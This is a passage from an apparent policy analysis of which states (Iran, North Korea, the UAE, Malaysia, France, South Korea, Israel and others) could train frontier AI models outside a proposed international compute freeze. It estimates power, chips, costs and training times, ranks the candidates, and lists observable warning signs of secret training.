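Iran generated about 380 billion kilowatt-hours a year before the war. North Korea generates about 25 billion, according to South Korean estimates, much of it from dams that produce less in the dry winter. The table shows how much of each country's output a cluster would use if it ran all year, with 30% added for cooling and other overhead.

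| Cluster | Total power | Share of Iran's output | Share of North Korea's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | 32 MW | 0.1% | 1% |
| First 200 MW of Stargate UAE | 260 MW | 0.6% | 9% |
| 250,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips | 680 MW | 1.6% | 24% |
| Colossus 2 in November 2026 | 1,620 MW | 3.7% | 57% |

In North Korea, a single frontier cluster would use about a tenth of the country's electricity, from a grid that already leaves many homes without power for much of the day. The government could impose further shortages on its people, but it would still have to move the power to one place over old lines. A site with its own power station would need fuel and turbines, which would mean more smuggling.

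On paper, the same cluster would use less than 1% of Iran's roughly 100,000 MW of generating capacity. But Anadolu Agency's *İran'da, ABD-İsrail saldırılarında elektrik santrallerinin* reports that by June the war had badly damaged more than 7,000 MW, of which engineers had repaired over 2,500 MW. In November 4,200 MW was still missing, enough for sixteen such sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran grapples with deepening energy crisis amid war deadlock* also reports damage to four gas-processing plants, and Iran gets 86% of its electricity from gas. The shortage began before the war. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran to ration electricity as war hits energy network* attributes it to years of underinvestment, partly due to sanctions, and the government had imposed similar power cuts before.

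Iran's state electricity company has announced nationwide cuts of two hours every other day from 1 December. A training run would lose about 4% of its time to the cuts, plus the time needed for restarts, but the government could exempt an important site or give it generators. Iran could therefore power one frontier cluster. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told The National that Iran lacks the stable power, modern grid and cooling infrastructure for large data centres, but this is a stronger objection to building a whole industry than to running one protected site.

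### North Korea's bomb as a precedent

North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. It was poorer than almost any state that might host AI training, and sanctions did not stop it. The treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It credits the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but lists four that acquired nuclear weapons outside it: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The draft treats one superintelligence built by an outsider as comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so by its standard an AI agreement with a record like the NPT's would be a failure.

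The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on materials. North Korea mines its own uranium, and its Yongbyon reactor, which produced the plutonium for its first weapons, follows a 1950s British design that needs no enriched fuel. North Korea bought and copied foreign technology, particularly for enrichment, but once it had the facilities it could keep making bomb material at home. It cannot make advanced AI chips, however, and smuggled chips do not help it make more.

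A large cluster is also harder to hide than a bomb programme. The Yongbyon reactor gives off roughly 25 MW of heat, and foreign analysts have tracked its operation for decades using satellite images of steam and warm water. A 200 MW site would give off about eight times as much heat. The If Anyone Builds It draft includes thermal imagery among the means parties could use to look for violations. North Korea did conceal one important plant, a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges, until it showed the plant to visiting American scientists in 2010. Centrifuges use very little power, though, so that plant is more comparable to a small cluster. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 11 MW in total, and North Korea has long experience of building underground.

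Finally, a bomb design from 1945 would still work today, so a country could take thirty years to build a bomb. A state training frontier AI could take that long only if a freeze stopped the frontier from advancing, in which case the nuclear comparison would be much closer.

### How it could still happen

The most plausible route is a smaller training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, if that is enough for a dangerous model. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could do such a run in about 290 days. If North Korea paid three times the normal price for the computing equipment, the cluster would cost about $800 million, which it could pay out of the Binance theft. The cluster would need about 4,000 Blackwell chips, which fit in 500 ordinary servers. The Indian company that supplied Russia in 2024 shipped more than twice that many servers in five months.

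Better training methods would make the small cluster more useful over time. The MIRI draft cites a trend in which the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model like GPT-6 Astra would take only 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train after three years, which 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform in about 107 days. A freeze that also restricted research would slow this trend, and a state with few experienced researchers couldn't sustain it alone.

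A patron could supply what Iran or North Korea lacks. Russia is close to both governments but has few chips to give. China has the chips and dominates North Korea's trade, but it would be a party to the agreement and has its own reasons to keep a dangerous model out of North Korea. Patrons could more easily supply finished products. *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the firm later sold Iran a satellite, which Iran used to target American bases. Sixteen A800s have only about as much computing power as five H100s.

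None of these routes leads to a cluster like the one behind GPT-6 Astra within the next few years, unless China left the agreement and chose to build it. The smaller run is a real possibility, especially for North Korea, which has the cash, the smuggling networks and nuclear weapons to discourage an attack. North Korea would have to get the chips before an agreement tightened supply, and then keep 10,000 of them working with staff who had never operated that many.

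### Using models that others trained

Both countries can already use strong AI without training it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up about a terabyte. Sixteen H100s together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft could run such a model. Iran's hypothetical 1,200 H100s could run 75 copies. Iran could also use them to adapt an open model for a particular purpose, and would exceed the MIRI draft's limit on post-training in about two and a half days.

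Iranian hackers have mostly used American models over the internet. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) describes groups that used Google's Gemini to write and debug malware, and ChatGPT to research industrial control systems. It concludes that AI very likely sped up existing operations rather than creating new kinds. In one campaign aimed at Iranian activists, investigators found that AI had not made up for the attackers' poor technical understanding.

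Google and OpenAI can close Iranian and North Korean accounts when they find them, but no one can recall an open model once a government has downloaded it. North Korea might also steal the weights of a closed model, which would spare it the cost of training one. Its hackers have already broken into one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges. A limit on training would not stop either country from using existing models.

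## France, Japan, South Korea and Israel

Most writers on AI agreements assume that wealthy democracies would join. Finke expects all of NATO, including France, to sign. Plans to control the chip supply usually rely on Japan and South Korea. Israel is in neither group, but it depends heavily on American weapons and aid.

The assumption that France, Japan, South Korea and Israel would join the agreement matters a great deal, because they have stronger technical workforces than most suspected havens. South Korea and Japan also supply memory, chemicals and equipment that chipmakers need. If they stayed out, the parties could no longer be confident of cutting off a haven's supplies.

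### When the assumption could fail

In one Chatham House scenario, allied states commit fully to one superpower in return for security and guaranteed access to AI. Japan and South Korea, which host tens of thousands of American troops, are already close to this position.

That bargain looks worse if the access is unreliable. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, because of a domestic cybersecurity concern. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) describes the cut-off of American allies as collateral damage and thinks a few more such episodes could persuade reluctant countries to help build a rival model.

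A freeze would also end work that some of these governments are paying for. Training A.X K1, a South Korean model released in January 2026, took about twice the computation the MIRI draft would allow. South Korea would have to stop training such models and let American and Chinese inspectors supervise smaller runs, while the United States and China kept the best existing models. It might refuse to join, or it might join, buy chips as a member and leave later.

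### What each country has and plans

All four countries depend on Nvidia for their largest projects. The table counts each chip as a Blackwell, worth 2.5 H100s. The French figure and the upper Japanese one instead use Colossus 2's ratio of chips to power, after allowing 30% for overhead. The last column assumes 40% utilisation and a single cluster.

| Country | Largest plan | H100-equivalents | GPT-6 Astra run |
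|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.4 GW campus near Paris | 1,270,000 | 23 days |
| Japan | 27,500 chips for the company Noetra | 69,000–127,000 | 230–420 days |
| South Korea | Over 260,000 chips for five owners | 650,000 | 45 days |
| Israel | Over 200,000 chips for four operators | 500,000 | 58 days |

**France** has the best-known AI developer in the four countries, Mistral. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200s, which are about as fast as H100s. If the run lasted 100 days, it used about 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1% of GPT-6 Astra's total. In 2025, Mistral announced a site south of Paris with 18,000 Blackwell chips. Repeating the Grok 4 run there would take about 320 days.

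The campus in the table is a much larger project that Mistral, Nvidia, the French state bank Bpifrance and Abu Dhabi's MGX announced in May 2025. They planned to start building in the second half of 2026 and open the first part in 2028. Electricity should be less of a problem than in most countries, since France exported an average of about 10 GW in 2024, mostly because of its nuclear plants. France would still rely on American chips and, for this campus, partly on Emirati money.

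**Japan**'s public spending on AI is very large relative to its computing capacity. Japan and the UAE account for nearly two-thirds of the government-backed AI investment that CNAS tracks worldwide, although that total includes both announced plans and money already spent. In 2024, the government planned more than ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) of support for AI and semiconductors by 2030. Much of that is for chip factories, which will not give Japan a training cluster soon.

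Japan's ABCI 3.0, a public research cluster that opened in 2025, has 6,128 H200s. The next large project is Noetra's 140 MW data centre, which Nvidia (2026) announced in July with the support of Japan's economy ministry. Noetra will use it to develop open models for robots and factories. The data centre could eventually do a frontier-scale run, but slowly, and Noetra has not yet shown that it can train a leading model.

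**South Korea** has several capable developers, including SK Telecom, Upstage and the internet company Naver. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that the government, Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and Naver would together deploy more than 260,000 of its chips. Each would get 50,000 or 60,000, enough for any one of them to repeat the GPT-6 Astra training run in 190 to 230 days. Getting the sites running may take longer than buying the chips, given the Carnegie model's estimate of 40 months for a South Korean project.

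South Korea also has more of the chip industry than the other three. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Samsung runs an advanced foundry. Rebellions, part of the group behind A.X K1, designs AI chips that Samsung manufactures, though these are for running models, not training them. If South Korea stayed outside an agreement, it might in time make usable training chips. But Samsung's factories need Dutch lithography machines, American tools and Japanese chemicals, so the parties to the agreement could obstruct this work by withholding supplies.

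**Israel** would start with few AI chips. Globes' *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (2026) reports that the new chips would be an estimated twentyfold increase, which implies that Israel has about 10,000 today. Even if those were all Blackwells, repeating the GPT-6 Astra run on them would take more than three years. A government-backed supercomputer run by Nebius will offer only 1,000 B200s over the coming years, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Access to National Supercomputer is Open* (2026).

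Nvidia (2026) announced on 30 November that Crusoe, Highrise AI, Nebius and SDS AI would install the 200,000 chips in phases through 2030. Globes puts the cost at $25 billion to $30 billion and the power at 450 to 500 MW, about 5% of Israel's average electricity demand. SDS, the only Israeli-owned company of the four, should receive about half the chips by 2029. Those chips could repeat the GPT-6 Astra run in 116 days if SDS put them in one cluster. However, Israel's electricity regulator stopped licensing data centres in July 2026 and had not resumed by the end of November.

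Israel has many AI specialists but no developer near the frontier. AI21 Labs, once its main hope, has changed its business focus four times and laid off 60% of its staff, according to a Globes interview with its founders. Amazon is buying another Israeli AI company, Decart, reportedly for at least $7.5 billion (Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition*, 2026). To become a haven, Israel would therefore have to build a laboratory and staff it with people who now mostly work for start-ups and American companies.

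Israel has stayed outside the NPT and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, so it has some experience of refusing a major treaty. But the United States tolerated that refusal, and would probably not tolerate Israel breaking an American-led freeze.

### How far South Korea is from the frontier

A.X K1 shows how far a good national project is from the frontier. It uses 33 billion weights for each token, and SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens:

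6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about 1/250 of Grok 4's training compute and 1/500 of GPT-6 Astra's. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar planned budget of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The company used up to 1,536 H200s for about 73 days. Dividing the FLOP by the chips and time gives roughly 204 trillion operations a second per chip, or 21% utilisation. SK Telecom could match Grok 4's computation with these three changes:

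| Change | Increase in computation |
|---|---|
| Raise utilisation from 21% to 40% | About 2 times |
| Extend the run from 73 to 145 days | About 2 times |
| Use 100,000 chips instead of 1,536 | 65 times |

The chips would cost about $3.2 billion at Colossus 2's prices, and any of the five owners in the Nvidia plan would have enough of them. Better utilisation would take skilled work. SK Telecom's engineers raised the speed of each chip from 95 trillion to 302 trillion operations a second in tests, mainly by changing how the chips divided the model between them. They had expected 384 trillion, so the company added 512 chips to finish on time. The network in its cloud environment contributed to the shortfall, and networks become harder to manage as clusters grow.

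SK Telecom would also need far more data. Increasing the model's active weights and training text by the same factor would require about 520 billion active weights and 160 trillion tokens. For its next model, A.X K2, the company had a pool of only 16.2 trillion tokens to choose from, according to Baek and colleagues. SK Telecom could reuse text or put much of the extra computation into post-training, where a model can learn from its own attempts at tasks. Either option would require methods that the company has not tried at this scale.

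SK Telecom's A.X K2 used about 15% less computation than its predecessor, A.X K1, but scored more than 30 percentage points higher on some tests. The company planned the model's main training run for 512 B200s over about 70 days. South Korean engineers are learning to train better models with less computation, but they aren't yet getting practice with frontier-scale clusters.

### Whether a group could do it together

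In the Oxford memo, Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries outside the United States and China could reach the frontier by pooling their chips, researchers and data. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so ten countries can share one run instead of each paying for its own. A shorter version of the argument, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, calls success "not guaranteed" but plausible.

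The memo counts 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States as of October 2025. Those chips would need a year to complete the GPT-6 Astra training run. The count is probably far too low, because the same data show fewer chips in the whole United States than OpenAI alone was using two months later. According to the memo, five new EU sites are expected to provide more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. One such site could roughly match the GPT-6 Astra cluster, but the EU had not chosen the locations when the memo was published.

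The memo's cost forecasts are out of date. It projected that the leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. Colossus 2 had cost an estimated $35.8 billion by August 2026. Excluding the building and power equipment, its estimated cost is still more than four times the 2026 forecast.

Leicht also thinks that no single one of these countries could do it alone, and prices a joint project at about $500 billion over four years:

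| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit domestic opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented computing until the sites open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies, such as Mistral | $25 billion |
| Electricity, grid work and foreign AI agents | $16 billion |

These are rough guesses by Leicht, who told Reed (2026) that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion. The total is large but not impossible for so many rich countries. For comparison, capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Alphabet should exceed $700 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings.

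Leicht's doubts are mainly political. Finance ministries would have to fund a speculative project with no clear customers, and Washington could block the project's chips or offer individual members a better deal to leave. Leicht expects the EU, Canada and Australia to be the most likely members, and thinks Japan and South Korea would probably stay away because they need American protection. In *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but worries that readers will take it as a case for doing nothing.

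The two sides also disagree about how far good ideas can replace chips. Abecassis and colleagues point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which got fairly close to the leading models for much less money. Leicht replies that the published costs of such models exclude spending on experiments and on the AI agents that now do much of a laboratory's work. The largest clusters have grown rapidly since the memo appeared, which supports Leicht's argument, at least for a group trying to keep up with the United States. Both sides accept that the group would need American chips.

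### Pooling outside an agreement

Leicht's price assumes that the American companies keep advancing. Under a freeze, a group outside the agreement would need much less. Three million Blackwells equal 7.5 million H100s, about 26 times what it takes to repeat the GPT-6 Astra run in 100 days. A cluster for that run would cost $9.3 billion. Even if experiments and staff tripled the bill, the total would be under $30 billion, which France or Japan could afford alone.

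The group would have to get its chips before the freeze or make its own. Leicht suggests that it could keep receiving American chips by threatening to withhold lithography machines and, if South Korea joined, memory. That threat would be weaker once the United States stopped racing to train larger models, although American companies would still want chips to run existing ones.

A group that included the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have lithography machines, memory, a foundry and the necessary chemicals. It would still lack American design software and some American parts, which could take years to replace. But it could eventually make its own AI chips, which no Gulf state could do. Keeping those three countries in the agreement would therefore matter more to the parties than stopping any single buyer of chips.

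Under Belfield's scheme, a group of democracies would have little reason to stay out, since they could pool their resources legally if they accepted supervision. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models together.

A freeze would leave no legal way to do the project and would also weaken the case for it. The memo's main concern is that the United States and China will pull ahead and exploit everyone else, which would happen more slowly if neither could train new models. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the memo, is among the best-known scientists warning about dangerous AI, and the project is meant to attract researchers by promising responsible development. Many of those researchers would presumably refuse to break a freeze intended to prevent a catastrophe.

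A project involving several governments and, by Leicht's estimate, more than 3,000 staff would also be hard to hide. A more realistic danger is that the countries lawfully build a shared cluster under a looser agreement, then fall out with Washington and leave the agreement, keeping the chips and an experienced team.

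## Ranking the candidates

The twelve states have different strengths. Malaysia has the most chips, the Gulf monarchies have ready money, France has spare electricity, and Russia has little left to lose from sanctions. Ranking them requires deciding what to measure and how far plenty of one input can make up for a lack of another.

### Seven indicators

| Indicator | How to measure it | Public data |
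|---|---|---|
| Chips running now | H100-equivalents operating on the state's territory, with a date | Fair for large sites, poor for small ones |
| Chips under national control | The part that the government or domestic companies own | Poor |
| Spare power and time to power | Megawatts free for a new site; months from approval to first chips | Fair for power, weak for time |
| Available capital | Money that could go to one project, against about $8 billion for a cluster like GPT-6 Astra's | Fair |
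| People who have run large training | The largest run a domestic team has finished, in FLOP | Fair for open models |
| Supplier dependence | Chips, parts, licences and operators that must come from likely parties | Good |
| Willingness to stay outside | Treaty record, official statements, and what the state would lose | Poor, since no government has faced the choice |

Even the best of these data have large gaps. Epoch AI estimates that its database of large data centres covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 MW are easy to miss, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor cooling equipment for satellites to photograph.

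Ownership is harder to establish than location. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* reports that under the 2025 chip deal, G42 would keep 20% of the chips going to the Emirates and American companies would get the rest, so counting every chip in the country would have overstated national control fivefold. In India, Dhanam Online's *Reliance, Meta to build India's first dedicated AI data centre in Jamnagar* reports that Meta will lease computing capacity from Reliance. This suggests that Reliance might own the chips, but Reliance's later remarks suggest that Meta does. Whether about 197,000 H100-equivalents count as Indian depends on which company owns them.

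The largest training run that a domestic team has finished is a better guide to a country's experience than its number of researchers or models, and by that measure every candidate is weak. Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's data by country, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all frontier training compute. The consultancy BCG (2026) measures talent by a country's share of the top 2,000 AI researchers, its share of the top 300 institutions, and job titles on LinkedIn, but many of the people counted may never have run a large cluster. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, credits South Korea with nine notable language models in 2025, third behind the United States with 104 and China with 62. Yet A.X K1, one of South Korea's main national models, was trained with about 1/500 of the compute used for GPT-6 Astra.

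### A ranking that counted plans as chips

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks the United Arab Emirates second, with 23.1 million H100-equivalents. Saudi Arabia is third with 7.2 million, and China is seventh with 400,000. Combs (2025) reported the ranking in August in *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds*.

Those chips can't all have been running, because TRG Datacenters gave the Emirates alone at least twice as many H100-equivalents as operating clusters held worldwide. TRG Datacenters took its data from Epoch AI, whose researchers had already published a count of operating clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) counted 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States in March 2025, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. The researchers estimated that their dataset covered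 10% to 20% of the true total. Since the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the dataset, the whole world had roughly 6 to 11 million H100-equivalents in such clusters.

The error likely comes from counting planned clusters as running ones. The dataset described in Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) includes both, with planned clusters marked "Planned" in a status column. Any total of computing power that isn't filtered on that column will include unbuilt data centres.

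TRG Datacenters' own figures suggest that this is what happened:

- It lists about 188,000 chips in the Emirates, which works out at 123 H100-equivalents per chip. A Blackwell chip is worth about two and a half.
- It gives the country 6.4 GW of power capacity. The campus in Abu Dhabi, which was only a plan and a building site at the time, would account for 5 GW of that.
- Each H100-equivalent would need about 0.28 kilowatts, a third of what Colossus 2 needs. That makes sense only for future chips, and Epoch AI does assume, for sites several years away, that chips will do 26% more work per watt each year.

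TRG Datacenters' ranking probably counts planned sites as well as running ones. This is an inference, because the article does not separate the two, but no other explanation fits the numbers nearly as well. Fifteen months after the ranking appeared, Epoch AI still counted no running chips at Stargate UAE. China also ranks low because the dataset's coverage of Chinese companies is particularly poor, and Epoch AI rounds the Chinese figures to one significant digit.

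Planned projects can be useful for ranking candidates, as long as they are not counted as installed chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, lists announced projects of a gigawatt or more. These total 5 GW each in the United Arab Emirates and India, 4 GW in South Korea and 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia. Malaysia is not on the list, although it has far more capacity running than any of these four countries.

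The ranking also depends on the unit used to measure computing capacity. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less computation per watt. A ranking by megawatts would therefore overstate the capacity of any host that bought its chips from Huawei.

### Averages and scarcest inputs

Most indexes average their indicators. BCG scores each country from 0 to 1 on nineteen measures and averages them within six groups, such as energy and compute. The compute score combines total data-centre capacity with access to the best chips, so a country can offset poor chip access with ordinary data centres. NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* cites a forecast of about 2,100 MW for Malaysia by the end of 2026, but the country's largest AI site has 473 MW. BCG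 uses total capacity because it found no comparable count of AI capacity. This matters little for comparing whole AI industries, which is BCG's purpose, but the method would be misleading for a single training run.

The scores for two invented states show how much of each input they have, as a percentage of what they would need to finish a run like GPT-6 Astra's in 100 days. The average weights chips at 40% and each of the other inputs at 20%.

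| Input | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10 | 50 |
| Electricity | 100 | 60 |
| Money | 100 | 55 |
| Engineers | 70 | 50 |
| **Weighted average** | **58** | **53** |
| **Scarcest input** | **10** | **50** |

State A ranks above State B on the average across inputs but far below it on the scarcest input, chips. State A has about 29,000 H100-equivalents and would need 1,000 days for the final run, while State B has 145,000 and would need 200. State A's spare electricity doesn't shorten its run because it has no additional chips to power.

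No fixed set of weights works for every case, because the input that limits a training run differs from state to state. If chips had a weight above about 47%, State B would come out ahead on the average too, but the same weights would also favour a state with many chips and no power station.

Ranking states by their scarcest input is therefore the better rule for training, with some allowance for substitutes. Under a freeze, a state with fewer chips can train for longer, and AI can replace some engineers. Money can buy almost every other input while suppliers are willing to sell, but much less once they stop, so a state's rank can be very different before and after a cut-off.

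A state's willingness affects whether it would try to train a frontier-scale model but not how fast it could do so, so willingness doesn't belong in either calculation. The comparison below keeps it separate.

### The twelve states side by side

The counts for France, Japan, South Korea and Israel, and the figure for chips being installed in the Emirates, come from State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, which lists Nvidia clusters as of 1 October 2026. Conversions to H100-equivalents use the same rates as in the earlier tables. The totals for the first four countries are minimums, because the index omits clusters whose owners publish no chip count. The last two columns are judgements.

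| State | H100-equivalents running | Owned by the state or its companies | Largest domestic run, FLOP | Scarcest input | Willingness to stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | None yet at Stargate UAE (Nov 2026) | 88,000 being installed (Oct 2026) | 5 × 10²⁴ | Engineers | Low |
| Saudi Arabia | 2,800 at a university, plus AMD chips of unknown number (Oct 2026) | These; licence for 88,000 (Nov 2025) | No estimate | Chips | Low |
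| Qatar | No count; first chips going in (2026) | Approval for up to 250,000 by 2028 | None found | Buildings | Low |
| Malaysia | 584,000 at Nusajaya (Oct 2026) | Few | None near the frontier | Engineers | Low |
| India | Up to 38,000 (Mar 2026) | Most of them | 7 × 10²³ | Chips | Medium |
| Russia | 10,000–50,000 (2025–26) | Nearly all | Up to 3 × 10²⁵, guessed from cost | Chips | Fairly high |
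| Iran | About 1,200, if its 2025 budget all went on chips | All | No estimate | Chips | High |
| North Korea | No sign of even 1,000 (2026) | All | None found | Chips | High |
| France | 1,600, plus 35,000 being installed (Oct 2026) | Nearly all | About 10²⁵ | Chips | Low |
| Japan | 24,000 (Oct 2026) | Nearly all | No estimate | Chips | Low |
| South Korea | 37,000 (Oct 2026) | Nearly all | 2 × 10²⁴ | Chips | Low |
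| Israel | 12,000 (Oct 2026) | None of them | None near the frontier | Chips | Low |

Ownership needs its own column because the chips in a country may belong to foreign companies. Israel's total, for example, includes 4,000 chips owned by the Dutch company Nebius and 2,048 owned by Nvidia.

Including some older reports would have changed the table. For example, a plan to supply ByteDance through a company called Aolani Cloud would have added 36,000 Blackwell chips to Malaysia's count. State of AI Report dropped that plan from its charts after Aolani published totals that could not have included those chips.

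### Three orders

The ranking below compares how soon each state could host a training run like GPT-6 Astra's without the parties' permission, if it chose to. In the first column, current trade and sanctions continue. In the second, the parties stop all supplies at the start of 2027, and each state keeps what is already on its territory. In the third, American supplies stop, but China is outside the agreement and sells chips to other non-parties.

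| State | Supplies continue | Supplies stop | China supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| India | 4 | 5= | 7= |
| Japan | 5 | 5= | 7= |
| Saudi Arabia | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Malaysia | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Israel | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Qatar | 9 | 10= | 9 |
| Russia | 10 | 5= | 3 |
| Iran | 11= | 10= | 10 |
| North Korea | 11= | 10= | 12 |

**If supplies continue**, money and building speed matter most. The Emirates rank first because they have both, along with finished buildings and, for now, the right to import chips without a licence. France and South Korea follow because they have developers who train models from scratch and plans for far more chips than they would need. France ranks slightly ahead because it has surplus electricity and Mistral's training runs are larger. South Korea would overtake France if its 260,000 chips were running before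 the new French campus opened in 2028. India can buy chips fairly freely but has less experience, and Saudi Arabia is still waiting for licences. Malaysia ranks only seventh because it would have to seize most of its chips and would then lose its suppliers.

This ranking assumes a fixed amount of compute, and no state on the list would keep up as the frontier grows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calculated that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents by about the end of 2027. Stargate UAE would have 2.02 million at its full gigawatt, which it would not reach before 2028.

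If chip supplies stop, planned chips no longer count and Malaysia rises to second. It would have less to lose by seizing the chips at Nusajaya, because nobody would sell to it anyway. The former owners might disable most of them, but if Malaysia got a tenth working, it would have 58,000 H100-equivalents, more than France or South Korea. It could still hire engineers after a cut-off, whereas the others could not buy chips. The Emirates stay ahead because G42 probably owns its chips already and Abu Dhabi has teams that have trained large models. Russia rises to joint fifth only because the states above it have stopped growing.

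The Emirates' first place depends on how much computing power Stargate UAE has, which no outsider has confirmed. State of AI Report lists 35,000 chips as being installed there. With only those chips, the site would have about a third of the computing power Epoch AI expected by 1 December, and a training run would take nearly three times as long. If none of the chips had arrived when supplies stopped, Malaysia would rank first. Malaysia could fall far down the ranking if most of Nusajaya's buildings turned out to be empty, or if the owners made nearly every chip useless.

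The date of the cut-off matters just as much. If it came at the end of 2028, South Korea and France might have several hundred thousand H100-equivalents each, and the second column would look much more like the first.

**If China supplies non-parties**, Russia and Saudi Arabia rise the most, because chips have been their main shortage and both could power a large Huawei cluster. Russia ranks above Saudi Arabia because Sber has trained sizeable models from scratch, though more Ukrainian strikes could reverse that order. Malaysia stays second because Chinese developers already rent computing power there and, with China outside the agreement, could bring complete teams without breaking any law at home. The ranking assumes that the wealthy democracies and India would get no Chinese chips, given the democracies' ties to Washington and India's border dispute with China.

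BCG thinks cheap Chinese models running on Chinese chips could become attractive abroad, and notes that China is now the main trading partner of 78 countries in the global south. But most AI programs written for Nvidia's chips would need rewriting for Huawei's, which would take every buyer time. The figure most likely to change this column is the number of chips China would supply. A quarter of Huawei's 2026 output would give one buyer a frontier-scale cluster, but a twentieth would provide only 44,000 H100-equivalents. Russia would then still need more than a year and a half for the training run, even with Chinese help.

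All three rankings would also mean much less if 10²⁶ FLOP were enough to train a dangerous model. If each country put its chips from the table into one cluster, France, South Korea, India and Japan could each finish such a run in two and a half to four months, and Russia in two to ten months. A country's willingness to host the run would then matter more than its rank by chip count.

### Signs of a move towards independent training

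Some signs would appear years before a training run. The earliest is probably a government buying more chips than its customers can use, especially through its own agencies. In the Emirates, those agencies need no licence and face no cap, so a large order from one of them would be stronger evidence than the same order from Microsoft. Large stocks of spare servers, power supplies and network switches would be another sign, because a buyer who expects to keep trading has little reason to store them. A surplus of chips alone proves nothing, since India's unused GPUs seem to reflect weak demand.

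Recruitment also starts early, and the people a state hires can indicate its plans. A state that wants its own frontier model needs people who have run pretraining on very large clusters, while one that wants to sell AI services needs people who can adapt models for banks and ministries. Few employers elsewhere have work for the pretraining specialists. A sudden jump in the size of a domestic laboratory's largest run, say from 5 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, would be stronger evidence than hiring, since the team would have encountered many of the problems of a large cluster.

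A host's contracts can also show that its plans have changed. It might replace a foreign operator with a local one, insist on administrator access to the machines, or let a monitoring arrangement lapse. It might also favour Nvidia's chips, which would be easier to use after a seizure than the ones Google and Amazon design for themselves. Any of these changes could have an ordinary commercial motive, so several together would be much stronger evidence than one.

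Construction is the easiest sign to see but among the hardest to interpret. Epoch AI recognises AI data centres in satellite images by a combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. These features show a site's approximate size a year or more before it opens, but a data centre that runs finished models looks the same from above. A site would be more suspicious if its owner linked all the buildings with a fast network, or if paying customers left while it kept drawing full power.

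A loss of public information can be a sign of secret training. Epoch AI conceals the names of the Chinese clusters in its dataset because their owners reportedly became less open after American think tanks wrote about them. A state preparing to train in secret might likewise withdraw its machines from public rankings or stop publishing customs records, as Russia has done with some high-tech goods. Wartime secrecy would look much the same, and the Gulf states now have good reason to hide their data centres from Iran.
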